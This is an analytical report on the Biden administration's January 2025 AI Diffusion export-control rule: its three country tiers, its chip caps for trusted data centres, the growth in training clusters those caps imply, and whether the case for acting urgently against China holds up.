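Later in the briefing, a reporter asked Sullivan to name the greatest geopolitical threat. He chose to talk about AI, and said the most consequential thing then happening was the "breathtaking speed" with which it would transform the world. He said AI would work either for the United States or against it, and that the stakes would be "just profound" if China determined its future. This is close to the stronger window argument, in which the winner of a contest shapes what follows, but Sullivan gave no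 date.

He told Bloomberg News in an interview the same day that the new administration might adjust the rule, but that he would be surprised if it looked at the same landscape for 120 days and dropped the rule's core. Two days before the 120 days ran out, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

Three days before he left office, Sullivan telephoned Axios with a warning. Axios opened its article by saying that the next few years will determine whether AI leads to catastrophe, and whether China or America prevails. This is the closest any of these statements comes to giving a length for the window, but it is Axios's paraphrase. Sullivan's quoted remarks are about the consequences of failure, which he thought could be "dramatic, and dramatically negative", with very lethal weapons in many more hands, lost jobs and a flood of misinformation. He added that he was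 not "an AI doomer".

The same article predicted that no single country would win, because once one made a large advance, others would soon match it through research, hacking or spying. It gave the example of the Soviet Union, which quickly followed the United States to the atomic and hydrogen bombs. That prediction is hard to reconcile with a decisive window. It is unclear whether Sullivan agreed with it, but he did want Trump to seek an agreement on AI with China's leader, Xi Jinping, which would make little sense if he expected one side to win outright.

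Julia Khersonsky, deputy assistant secretary for strategic trade at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gave the bureau's own public briefing on 15 January. The BIS information page links to a video of the briefing but provides no transcript.

The comparison below covers the January statements. The preamble's entry covers its account of the risks. Elsewhere in the rule, BIS set limits meant to keep some trusted foreign data centres about 12 months behind the largest clusters. The 12-month gap was a target for those buyers, not an estimate of how far behind China was.

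| Statement | Capability expected | Date | Size of the US lead over China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble | Models that help malicious actors threaten US security, as capabilities improve | None | None |
| Press release | The same, with weapons, cyber operations and surveillance now among the things models "will" enable | None | None |
| Fact sheet | Powerful AI that could worsen the same dangers | None, though it alleges misuse "today" | None |
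| Press call | AI that exceeds human capabilities in fields from physics to electrical engineering, as developers projected | "In the very near future" | Six to 18 months, from unnamed "estimates" |

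## Why did the rule divide countries into three groups?

Officials defended the rule as protecting the American lead over China, but older controls already kept the best AI chips out of China, and most of the new restrictions fell on other countries. In the rule's preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reasoned that exporting advanced models, or the means to produce them, always raises the risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer is a vetted company in an allied country with strong export controls. It also thought the world would miss much of AI's benefit unless trusted buyers abroad could get chips in bulk, and that American developers might need large clusters overseas to stay ahead. BIS therefore required a licence everywhere and relaxed the requirement according to the risk it saw in each destination, which produced three groups that lawyers and reporters called tiers.

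### Tier 1: the United States and 18 partners

Twelve of the partners were European: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Spain, Italy, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. Companies based in these countries could buy any number of AI chips without a licence after signing a one-time certificate about how they would use them. They could also receive controlled model weights without a licence.

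BIS gave two tests for this group. The government had to have taken measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and the country had to have an "ecosystem" that would lead firms to use advanced models to serve security and foreign policy interests the country shared with the United States.

A government's export laws and enforcement record give at least a starting point for checking whether it prevents diversion. The ecosystem test is vaguer, and unusual for an export control, because it concerns what a country will contribute rather than what it might leak. The test makes more sense if BIS thought of AI leadership as something a coalition holds jointly. But BIS listed the countries without showing how any of them had passed the tests.

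The three groups do not closely follow alliances. Tier 1 includes only 13 of NATO's 32 members, counting the United States, and 10 of the European Union's 27. It also includes Ireland, which is not in NATO, and Taiwan, which has no defence treaty with the United States.

### Tier 2: everyone else

BIS put every destination that was neither in Tier 1 nor under a US arms embargo into the middle group. Poland, Portugal, Israel and Singapore were therefore in the same group as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. BIS could group them this way without finding that Poland and the Emirates were equally risky, because it only had to decide that neither belonged in Tier 1.

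Gibson Dunn thinks the US government put these countries in Tier 2 because it believed none of them had yet adopted the kinds of controls on AI chips and computing power that Tier 1 governments had. This is the firm's inference, since BIS did not put it that way when it set out the groups. The explanation is plausible for Singapore, a trading hub through which many electronics pass, but harder to apply inside the EU. Spain was in Tier 1 and Portugal in Tier 2, although both apply the same EU regulation on exports of dual-use goods. The difference would have to lie in national controls or enforcement, in the vaguer ecosystem test, or in something BIS did not state.

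BIS also had longer lists of favoured countries. Country Groups A:5 and A:6 in its regulations include Poland, Israel and Singapore, and BIS still used those groups in the same rule to decide which destinations needed a licence for less powerful chips. So it apparently trusted some countries with most sensitive technology but not with unlimited AI chips.

Buyers in Tier 2 had several ways to get chips, depending on the quantity:

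- **Small orders.** One buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. BIS considered this far too little to train the most advanced models.
- **Licensed orders.** BIS would presume in favour of larger sales until the country reached its cap, and refuse them after that. A government that gave the United States security assurances could have its cap raised by up to 100%, but its country would stay in Tier 2.
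- **Trusted status.** A data-centre operator that BIS approved as a National Validated End User (NVEU) got its own, much larger allowance, outside the country cap.

BIS presumed it would deny requests to send controlled model weights to companies based in Tier 2 countries. Those companies' customers and staff could still use the most advanced American models over the internet, and the rule placed no new limits on that access.

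In the preamble, BIS wrote that buyers in these countries could develop "any AI models short of the frontier" while the United States stayed protected from the most serious threats. It also said that the caps were meant to push operators to seek trusted status. For that status, an NVEU had to show that it no longer depended on advanced AI chips or networking equipment from companies based in China or the other embargoed countries, and its government needed an arrangement with Washington. Gibson Dunn thought these conditions would encourage countries to align technologically with the United States over time.

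The change would have affected countries in the group differently. Polish companies would have lost their freedom to buy without a licence. Gulf companies had needed a licence for any quantity since BIS widened its controls in October 2023, so the new rule would have made small orders easier.

### Tier 3: the embargoed countries

The third group consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. BIS did not draw up this list with AI in mind. Gibson Dunn's copy includes China (with Hong Kong), Russia, Iran and North Korea, but also Haiti, the Central African Republic and Cyprus, an EU member.

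BIS left the existing near-ban in place for these countries. It would presume denial of any licence application for advanced data-centre chips, however few, and trusted operators could not build data centres there at all. Some chips not designed or marketed for data centres could still go there if the exporter notified BIS at least 25 days ahead. The main addition was the control on model weights, and BIS would also presume denial of licences to export them.

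BIS restricted Tier 3 because of who would use the chips. In October 2022, it had determined that military and intelligence services there would use advanced AI for planning, logistics, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and it believed that even small numbers of chips could help them. In Tier 2, BIS was mostly concerned about quantity. It was willing to let thousands of chips through but worried about clusters large enough to train a frontier model.

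### Why headquarters counted

A test based only on a data centre's location would be easy to evade, because a company can open a subsidiary almost anywhere, as Chinese buyers of restricted chips had done. BIS had already applied its controls to Chinese-owned companies worldwide in 2023, and in the diffusion rule it extended this approach to companies from every country. A company counted as Tier 1 only if it, its headquarters and its ultimate parent were all in Tier 1 countries. An Emirati company's data centre in Germany would therefore not have qualified for unlimited chips, and a Chinese company's data centre there would have faced the same presumption of denial as one in Shanghai.

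Being based in Tier 1 also gave a company advantages abroad. The rule's binding text let these companies keep controlled weights in Tier 2 countries if the facility met the Bureau of Industry and Security's security standards. They could also apply to become a Universal Validated End User (UVEU), which let them build data centres in any country outside Tier 3 under one approval. According to the bureau's guidance, chips that a UVEU installed did not count against the host country's cap. A large American cloud company with this status could therefore have put more chips in Malaysia than all the Malaysian companies without trusted status could buy together.

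The location of a company's headquarters is a crude guide to who controls it. A German firm with a German parent would have counted as a Tier 1 buyer even if a Chinese investor owned a large minority stake. BIS required operators seeking trusted status to report almost any shareholding or debt held by someone from an embargoed country, but it did not require this of ordinary Tier 1 buyers.

The rule is also unclear about whether the country cap applied to an American company that built in Malaysia without UVEU status. Under one clause, BIS presumes it will approve licences for companies based in Tier 1, wherever they build, but another clause applies the cap to anything sent to Malaysia. Under BIS's guidance, licensed chips for a company without trusted status count against the host country's cap, which suggests that the cap would have applied.

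### Rented computing power

Controls on buying chips do little if a barred company can rent them. BIS had long held that renting out computing power was not an export, so it placed conditions on the companies that owned the chips. For example, Tier 1 buyers signed a certificate promising not to rent chips to customers from outside Tier 1 for training controlled models without BIS's permission. This limit also depended on where a customer was headquartered, so a Brazilian company could not avoid it by renting through an office in Paris.

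BIS went further with trusted operators. It barred them, and their parents and subsidiaries, from training a controlled model anywhere outside Tier 1, and from renting computing power for such training to anyone based outside Tier 1. The rental ban applied wherever the data centre was, so a UVEU would have needed permission to let a Saudi company train such a model in Ohio.

Trusted operators could continue their everyday cloud business, selling access to finished models and renting out chips to run them. BIS wrote that it would ban such rentals only if the government put equivalent restrictions on computing resources in the United States. Trusted operators could also fine-tune a controlled model in Tier 2, as long as this took no more than 25% of the operations used to train the original.

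Gibson Dunn describes these conditions as an attempt to stop companies in embargoed countries from renting AI computing power abroad, but the rule's text is narrower. A Chinese company that rented 10,000 chips in Japan to train a model well below the threshold would not have breached the training conditions, though older rules on military users might have applied.

### Where a trusted company could put its chips

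UVEU status came with limits on where a company could keep its chips, which Gibson Dunn says had no precedent in US export regulations. The company had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in Tier 1 countries and could put no more than 7% in any single Tier 2 country. A company headquartered in the United States also had to keep at least half of its AI computing power there. BIS added up the TPP of all the advanced chips the corporate group owned and required a report on them twice a year.

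An American company with UVEU status and computing power equal to one million H100s would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and at least 750,000 in Tier 1 as a whole. It could place no more than 70,000 in any one Tier 2 country, so it would need at least four such countries to use the full 250,000 allowed in Tier 2. A French company of the same size and status would face the same 75% minimum for Tier 1 and 7% cap for each Tier 2 country, but would not have to keep any of its computing power in France.

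Because these limits are shares of what a company owns, they let large companies put far more chips in a country than small ones. A company would need to own more than 1.4 million H100 equivalents to put 100,000 in one Tier 2 country, while a company that owned 100,000 could put only 7,000 there. BIS's guidance suggests that the smaller company could have applied for NVEU status instead, which would have allowed it more chips because the NVEU allowance did not depend on what a company owned elsewhere.

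The limits alone would not have kept frontier training out of Tier 2. At a third of their peak speed, 70,000 H100s would take about seven weeks to reach 10^26 operations, so the company in the example could have had a cluster in each of three Tier 2 countries that could train a controlled model. A separate ban on training such models there prevented that training. Presumably BIS wanted both because it is easier for an inspector to count the chips in a building than to find out what someone has run on them.

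### Two aims, and which one needs a critical window

Two descriptions of the rule's purpose circulated in January 2025. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the rule as targeting the diversion of chips through third countries, as part of a wider effort to close off China's access to advanced computing. In BIS's press release, as on the press call, Sullivan emphasised keeping frontier training in the United States and allied countries. Each description fits some of the rule's provisions.

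If BIS could track every chip so that none reached China unnoticed, the caps on Tier 2 countries would lose much of their purpose, since one reason for them was to leave fewer chips to smuggle. The limits on NVEUs would remain almost as useful. BIS would already have vetted these operators' owners, staff and security, yet it still held them about a year behind the largest clusters. That limit makes sense mainly as a way to keep the most advanced training elsewhere.

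| Provision | Against diversion to China | Keeping frontier training in trusted countries |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption of denial for Tier 3 and companies based there | Main purpose | Also helps |
| Worldwide licensing and buyers' certificates | Main purpose, by showing BIS where chips go | Some help, through the terms on renting |
| Security standards for trusted data centres | Main purpose, for chips and weights | Little |
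| Country caps | Fewer chips to smuggle | Clusters stay small |
| NVEU limits | Little, after vetting | Main purpose |
| Ban on training controlled models outside Tier 1 | Weights start out in safer places | Main purpose |
| UVEU limits of 75% and 7% | Fewer chips at risk | Main purpose |
| Half of a US company's chips at home | Very little | Favours the United States over its partners |

The argument for preventing chip diversion does not depend on a critical window. If advanced chips help the Chinese military, the United States has a reason to withhold them whether AI develops quickly or slowly, and that reason would be about as strong in 2030 as in 2025. BIS had made this argument in 2022 without claiming that the next few years would be decisive.

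The case for keeping frontier training out of Tier 2 depends much more on timing, because the restriction burdened friendly countries and American companies in return for a delay. BIS planned to raise the NVEU limits as the largest clusters grew, so an approved operator in Poland could have built in 2026 roughly what an American company needed for frontier training in 2025. A year's delay is very valuable if something decisive happens during that year. Otherwise, the United States has annoyed an ally only to have Poland get the same capability a little later.

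BIS gave a reason for delay that does not depend on a decisive period. It wrote that "staged" diffusion would let people understand the risks of each generation of models, and develop safeguards, before the most advanced weights and largest clusters spread worldwide. This reason applies equally to early and late generations, provided that somebody uses the delay to test the models. Another such reason is the fear that a host government might seize or misuse a large cluster. BIS required trusted operators to have procedures for preventing the seizure of chips.

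Neither reason does much to explain why American companies had to keep half their chips in the United States. Norway and Japan had passed BIS's tests. Although BIS thought that some risk remained even among allies, it let an American company without UVEU status put every chip it owned in Norway. The requirement applied only to companies that wanted easy access to Tier 2, and BIS gives no reason for the figure where the preamble introduces it. The better explanations are Sullivan's warning about offshoring, or a belief that the country hosting the next few generations of training would keep an advantage long afterwards.

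## What growth in AI training did the chip caps assume?

The limits on trusted foreign data centres come closest to an official forecast of AI development in what the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published with the rule. In the December draft, which Transformer quotes, BIS wrote that it would keep these operators' clusters "approximately 12 months, or one generation, behind" the largest that it expected companies to build for training the most advanced models. Gibson Dunn describes the same lag in the published preamble. To set a cap for 2027 this way, BIS needed an expected size for the largest clusters of 2026. The binding text contains the caps but no such forecast, so readers have to infer it from the caps.

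A "generation" is a less precise measure than "12 months". In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper for the think tank CSIS, Harithas (2025) defines the frontier generation as starting at 10^26 training operations, ten times the roughly 10^25 used for models such as GPT-4. Epoch AI had estimated that training compute was growing 4.5-fold a year, a rate at which a tenfold increase takes about 18 months. By Harithas's definition, an operator 12 months behind would be less than a generation behind.

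### The quarterly schedule

The limits applied to National Validated End Users (NVEUs), the operators that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would approve one country at a time. In the binding text, BIS capped the computing power each company could have installed in each country and raised the cap every quarter until the start of 2027.

| Quarter | Cap (million TPP) | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
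| 2025 Q1 | 633 | 40,000 |
| 2025 Q2 | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| 2025 Q3 | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025 Q4 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026 Q1 | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026 Q2 | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| 2026 Q3 | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| 2026 Q4 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027 Q1 to Q4 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

The right-hand column is each cap divided by 15,825, almost exactly the TPP of one H100. These figures are not in the regulation, but they are all round numbers, so BIS very probably chose a number of H100s first and converted it to TPP. *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House fact sheet on the rule, gives the limits directly in chips, with 320,000 for a trusted national operator "over the next two years" and 50,000 for a country's other buyers.

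Each figure in the table is a running total. An operator that used its whole allowance of 40,000 H100s in early 2025 could add 20,000 in the second quarter, and it could also replace chips that broke or that it sold.

The cap limited one company's chips in one country, so it is only an upper bound on the size of a cluster. A company could split its allowance among several buildings. With approval in three countries, it could have owned 960,000 H100 equivalents in 2027. Two approved operators in the same country would each have had a full allowance.

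### Working back to the forecast

The cap rises eightfold, from 40,000 H100 equivalents in early 2025 to 320,000 in early 2027, an average of about 2.8-fold a year. It triples in the first year and rises 2.7-fold in the second. Transformer used the same endpoints in the draft and concluded that BIS expected the largest training clusters to roughly triple each year.

If the cap always stood 12 months behind, each one gives the largest cluster that BIS expected a year earlier:

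| Date | Implied largest cluster (H100 equivalents) | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 40,000 | Cap for early 2025 |
| Early 2025 | 120,000 | Cap for early 2026 |
| Early 2026 | 320,000 | Cap for early 2027 |
| Early 2027 | About 900,000 | Another year of 2.8-fold growth |

BIS published no figure that corresponds to the last row. The other rows assume that BIS applied the lag exactly, though it wrote "approximately". The growth rate is more certain than the sizes. If BIS had a lag of nine or 15 months in mind, the 320,000 would belong to spring 2026 or late 2025, respectively, but the cap would still have grown eightfold in two years.

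BIS may also have adjusted the caps for reasons unrelated to cluster sizes, such as diplomacy or fear of smuggling. But the first and last figures in the NVEU schedule are the same in the December draft and the final rule. Between the two versions, BIS rewrote the country cap and cut the share of its chips that a Universal Validated End User (UVEU) could put in one Tier 2 country from 10% to 7%. It apparently treated the NVEU schedule as a technical matter and the other numbers as open to negotiation.

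A forecast of 2.8-fold annual growth was cautious by the standards of the time. In the median scenario of Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because training compute depends on how long a run lasts as well as how fast the cluster is. But if clusters grew only 2.8-fold a year, runs would have to last 1.6 times as long each year for training compute to grow 4.6-fold, and a three-month run in 2025 would become an eight-month run in 2027. Epoch AI expected most of the growth to come from spending on hardware, which it had seen rise about threefold a year. Since each dollar also buys more computing power over time, clusters would have grown more than threefold a year.

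BIS's implied growth rate is, however, higher than the forecast growth of the world's total stock of AI computing power. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites a forecast that this stock will grow 2.25-fold a year, as the number of chips grows 1.35-fold and the performance of each chip grows 1.65-fold. BIS therefore expected the largest clusters to take a growing share of the world's chips.

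A forecast that was too low would have made the caps stricter than BIS intended. If the largest cluster in early 2025 had 120,000 H100 equivalents, as BIS's figures imply, and clusters then grew at Epoch AI's full 4.6-fold annual rate, an operator with 320,000 in early 2027 would be about 16 months behind instead of 12.

In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security said only that performance "may continue" to improve, but its caps assumed that developers would greatly increase the scale of their models. Both could be true, since clusters could grow eightfold while models improved only a little. In that case, though, a 12-month lag in cluster size would have offered little protection.

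The White House fact sheet includes a rougher forecast of how many chips the largest companies would own in total. Officials wrote that 7% of a UVEU's computing power would probably amount to "hundreds of thousands of chips". If 7% were only 200,000 chips, the company would own nearly 2.9 million. If officials instead meant the total across all Tier 2 countries, where the limit was 25%, 200,000 chips would imply that the company owned 800,000. Either way, they expected some American or allied companies to own several times as many chips as the largest cluster had in early 2025.

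### The country cap

BIS changed the cap on buyers without trusted status after the December draft. According to Transformer, the draft set it at 507 million TPP for 2025 (about 32,000 H100s), rising to 1,020 million by 2027 (about 64,000). The final cap was 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. Countries could have bought 56% more in 2025 than under the draft, but 23% less by the end of 2027.

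The country cap was fixed at 50,000 H100 equivalents, so it could not stay 12 months behind the largest clusters as they grew. On BIS's implied forecast, the largest cluster was that size in spring 2024. A buyer that somehow obtained a whole country's allowance would have been less than a year behind in early 2025 and more than three and a half years behind at the end of 2027. The country cap would have fallen from about 40% of the largest cluster's size in early 2025 to about 6% in early 2027.

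In practice, a country could have more chips than the cap's total. BIS described the cap as an "installed base" but counted only chips licensed from 2025 onwards, so a country that had bought many chips in 2024 could keep them and still buy 50,000 more. Small orders and trusted operators' chips did not count towards the cap either, and government assurances could raise the allowance to about 100,000.

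Harithas argues that the caps would become much more restrictive as chips improved. He calculates that the allowance of 50,000 H100s equals only 21,987 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or 13,192 of its later GB300s. This is a little misleading, because TPP measures computing power, not the number of chips. Those 13,192 GB300s do as many operations a second as the 50,000 H100s, and they take up less space and use less electricity. Newer chips often have faster memory, which TPP doesn't measure, so buyers would probably have got slightly more useful work from the same allowance in 2027 than in 2025. Harithas is right that the allowance would have shrunk relative to what the leading companies had, which is what mattered to a country hoping to compete with them.

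### Why the figures stop in 2027

BIS set no figures for later years, citing changing conditions, but promised in the binding text to review the country caps for those years annually with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense.

The 2027 row of the NVEU table suggests that the forecast ran out even earlier. BIS raised the cap in every quarter of 2025 and 2026, then kept it at 320,000 for all of 2027. BIS probably had a forecast for about two years, repeated the last figure for the third, and meant to revise it. With a 12-month lag, the flat cap would otherwise mean that BIS expected the largest cluster not to grow at all during 2026, which is much less likely. Without a revision, a trusted operator at the end of 2027 would have been limited to the size of the largest cluster in early 2026, a lag of about 21 months.

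The schedule could also reflect a belief that the years to 2027 would be decisive. Harithas writes that the United States may think artificial general intelligence is two to three years away and that alienating Tier 2 countries is an acceptable tradeoff. A three-year schedule starting in January 2025 fits that timeline well, but he offers this as a guess about official thinking and cites no official who held the view.

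The regulation gives some reason to doubt that BIS expected the danger to pass after 2027. If it had, it could have let the country caps expire. Instead, it would refuse licences once a country reached its cap, and it planned to review the caps every year, which would be of little use if it expected the contest to be over by 2028. The more ordinary explanation for the 2027 date is that companies order chips and plan data centres a year or two ahead, so officials could make a reasonable forecast for 2026 and a much worse one for 2028.

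The schedule shows that BIS expected fast change in the near term. It thought a cap set for one quarter would be out of date by the next, which is unusually precise for an export control. This supports the view that AI was moving quickly in 2025 and 2026, but it doesn't establish that the period was decisive.

### What companies were building

BIS's implied forecast for early 2025, a training cluster equivalent to 120,000 H100s, was about right. Transformer reported in January 2025 that companies had trained the models then on the market on clusters equivalent to about 20,000 H100s, and were thought to be training the next ones on about 100,000. That was the size of Colossus, the cluster Elon Musk's xAI had just built. At 2.8-fold annual growth, a trusted operator with the 40,000 chips allowed in the first quarter of 2025 would have been about 11 months behind Colossus.

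The same operator would have had twice the computing power used to train the leading models on the market. BIS measured the lag from the clusters that companies were building, which were well ahead of those used to train the models already available. So in early 2025, the cap alone would not have stopped a trusted operator in Poland from training a model comparable to the best available.

Harithas gives a much lower figure for Colossus. He describes 100,000 H100 equivalents as three times its capacity, which would put it at about 33,000. He may have counted only the chips running at some point in 2024, but the news report he cites for the comparison has 100,000 H100s in its headline. If the lower figure were right, BIS would have allowed trusted foreign operators to match the largest American cluster from the start.

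According to the same headline, Musk planned to double Colossus to 200,000 chips by adding equal numbers of H100s and H200s, which have the same TPP. BIS's caps imply a largest cluster of 170,000 in the second quarter of 2025 and 220,000 in the third. If Colossus had reached its planned size in mid-2025, it would have matched BIS's forecast almost exactly.

Chip prices allow a rough check of the 320,000 H100 equivalents that BIS implied for early 2026. Harithas puts the cost of 50,000 H100s at about $1.25 billion, or $25,000 each. In May 2025, Epoch AI put the clusters already under construction at around $10 billion, which would buy 400,000 H100s at that price. The real number of chips would be lower because Epoch AI's figure also covers servers, switches and cables, but newer chips provide more computing power per dollar. The result is probably a few hundred thousand H100 equivalents, which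 is close to the BIS figure.

Other plans suggest that BIS's forecast for the following year was too low. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that Harithas cites, projected ten or more gigawatt-scale data-centre campuses in the United States within two years. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling, so a gigawatt could power about 700,000 H100s, or newer chips with considerably more total computing power. A company need not use a whole campus for one training run, but if several campuses of that size existed by early 2027, a largest cluster of 900,000 H100 equivalents would seem ordinary.

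In early 2026, the Commerce Department considered a draft rule that would have imposed its heaviest requirements on anyone operating 200,000 or more GB300s in one country, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. By Harithas's conversion, this is about 760,000 H100 equivalents. The Biden administration's NVEU cap, which also applied to one company's chips in one country, would have allowed at most 320,000 through the end of 2027. At the 200,000 threshold, the draft required talks between governments and a commitment to invest in American AI infrastructure, but it did not set a limit. Commerce evidently thought that foreign projects more than twice the size of the final NVEU cap were likely enough to need rules. Of all these figures, only those for early 2025 describe clusters that companies had already built.

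The largest clusters were also where BIS wanted them. Harithas reports, from SemiAnalysis's data, that the United States had over half of the world's AI data-centre capacity and Tier 1 had more than three quarters, which matches the minimum shares that BIS set for American UVEUs. North America's planned capacity for 2027 was about four times that of the Asia-Pacific region, and also about four times that of Europe and the Middle East combined. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States has about five times as much AI supercomputing capacity as China, and attributes this lead to export controls that began before the diffusion rule.

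One could argue from these shares that the caps would have done little harm, because few frontier clusters were going to Tier 2 anyway. Harithas thinks this underestimates the effect on countries that had planned their economies around data centres. Malaysia was on track to have the world's third-largest capacity by 2026, and India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had similar hopes. The same evidence weakens the case for the caps as a way to keep frontier training in the United States. If companies were already building their largest clusters there without a cap, the caps mattered mainly as insurance against a change in their plans.

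### Models above 10^26 operations

BIS's threshold for controlling model weights is another way to test how fast it expected training to grow. In December 2024, BIS knew of no model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The first in Epoch AI's data is Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, about a month after BIS issued the rule. Kumar and Manning counted two such models by April.

Kumar and Manning forecast how quickly the number of models above each threshold would rise. They first projected that the total computing power used for AI worldwide would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. Finally, they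 counted the simulated models that exceeded each threshold.

Epoch AI used a different method, starting from the expected spending on the largest training run, and also projected the number of models above 10^26:

| Date | Forecast by | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | Epoch AI | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| End of 2028 | Kumar and Manning | 45 | 81 | 148 |
| 2030 | Epoch AI | 61 | 235 | 528 |

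Epoch AI's low and high figures come from scenarios of weak and strong investment, while Kumar and Manning's are the bounds of a 90% confidence interval. The forecasts are broadly consistent. If Epoch AI's median rose at a steady rate between 2027 and 2030, it would reach about 120 at the end of 2028, which is above Kumar and Manning's median but inside their interval.

Both counts are probably too low. Epoch AI's data cover only notable models, such as those that are widely used or highly cited, and count DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one because the company made R1 by training V3 further. Kumar and Manning also warn that their figures do not directly show how many models the rule would have controlled, since they include models that the US government might not have reached.

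Even in the lowest forecast, ten models pass 10^26 operations by December 2026, a threshold no known model had passed in December 2024. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run would instead catch a steady 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. BIS's 12-month lag was a relative limit of this kind, while 10^26 was fixed unless BIS amended the rule, so the two limits would soon have diverged. By 2027, a trusted operator with 320,000 chips running at a third of their peak speed could have reached 10^26 operations in about 11 days, had the rule not separately banned such training outside Tier 1.

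### Whether a smaller cluster means weaker AI

BIS could count chips, but it cared about what the resulting models could do. A year's lag in cluster size doesn't necessarily mean a year's lag in capability, partly because a company with fewer chips can train for longer. If a leading developer used 900,000 H100 equivalents for three months in early 2027, an operator with 320,000 would need about eight and a half months to perform the same number of operations. If both started at once, the operator would finish about five and a half months later. In practice the delay could be longer, because a company that uses all its chips for one training run for most of a year can't run many experiments, or shorter if the company has better training methods.

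The comparison also assumes that developers put most of their computing power into one very large training run. Increasingly, they also use reinforcement learning, in which a model already trained to predict text attempts many problems, a program scores the answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely. Generating the attempts is a large share of the work, and separate groups of chips can do it with little communication, so a developer can spread it over several sites. The size of its largest cluster then matters less than the total number of chips it owns. The NVEU cap would still have limited the total in one country, but a company with approvals in three countries could have combined three allowances.

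If a leader put 30% of a 900,000-chip cluster into training, the share Kumar and Manning estimate for 2027, it would use 270,000 chips. An operator that put all of its 320,000 chips into training would use more than the leader. This comparison exaggerates how easily the operator could catch up, because the 30% is an estimate for the whole industry and a leading developer would own other clusters. Developers use the other 70% to serve customers, test new ideas and run their own models as research assistants, which may help them build the next model sooner. A company with a third as many chips could run only a third as many copies of an equally demanding assistant. If these assistants speed up research much, a 12-month lag in chips could become a longer lag in capability.

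Serving a capable model to many people also takes chips. Harithas notes that Chinese companies were still short of computing power for deployment after DeepSeek's success, and IFP reports that Chinese technology firms repeatedly call the lack of chips their greatest obstacle. Companies in Tier 2 countries such as Poland could have avoided this constraint by using American models over the internet as soon as developers released them, even while local data centres were limited to chips for the previous year's models.

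## Does the argument for acting at once hold up?

In its fact sheet on the rule, the White House wrote that the United States "must act decisively" to lead the transition to AI. Officials never set out a complete argument for acting in January 2025, but one can build it from their remarks. It needs five premises:

1. Very capable AI is near.
2. The United States has a real lead over China, but a short one.
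3. The places where companies build large amounts of computing power in these years will be hard to change later.
4. Export controls can affect those choices in time.
5. Waiting would cost more than acting on a mistaken rule.

If all five premises hold, an imperfect rule in January 2025 was better than a careful one a year later. Officials stated only part of each premise and left listeners to infer the rest.

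| Premise | What officials said | What a listener has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Very capable AI is near | Many developers projected it | That the developers were right, and by when |
| The lead is real but short | Estimates put it at six to 18 months | That whoever leads when such AI arrives gains a lasting advantage |
| Location is hard to reverse | Chip and battery factories went abroad and were expensive to bring back | That data centres are like factories |
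| Controls can work in time | The rule would keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies | That training would otherwise have left, and soon |
| Waiting costs more | Delay would let buyers stockpile, and every minute counted | What a mistaken rule would cost |

The most important added premise is that leading at the right moment brings a lasting advantage. Without that premise, a one-year lead gives about a year of advantage.

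### How near, and how decisive

Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) supplies both the missing step and a date. The company, which develops the Claude models and supported the rule, claimed that the first nation to build "powerful AI" would gain "a decisive strategic advantage". By "powerful AI" it meant systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer as an office worker does, work alone on a task for days or weeks, and operate laboratory equipment through digital connections. It expected such systems as soon as late 2026 or 2027. Elsewhere in the comment, filed on 29 April 2025, it wrote that they could be 18 to 36 months away, or between October 2026 and April 2028.

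Anthropic's claim is much easier to check than anything officials said on the press call, but the company did not explain why a rival that built powerful AI a year later would remain at a disadvantage. It also expected Americans to spend the five to ten years after powerful AI arrived turning it into benefits, which would give others a long time to catch up.

Rhodium Group, a research firm, points out in its early 2025 analysis *Silent Saboteurs* that developers of closed models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, have a business interest in controls because they lose pricing power when Chinese companies release cheap open models. That interest doesn't make the forecast wrong, and Nvidia, which opposed the rule, had an obvious interest in selling more chips.

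RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) makes the opposite case on timing. It proposes that the real contest is an "AI diffusion marathon", rather than the sprint to artificial general intelligence that it says national security circles expect one country to win in the next few years. (Diffusion here means the spread of AI through an economy, whereas in the rule's title it means the spread of chips and models around the world.) On this view, being first to build a system matters less than getting businesses, schools and government to use it well.

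In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses cases from Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan to argue that technological leadership depends less on inventing things first than on spreading them widely. He discussed the book on Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025). A commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS 2025), applies the same idea to AI, arguing that the country that gains most economically and militarily won't necessarily be the one with the best models.

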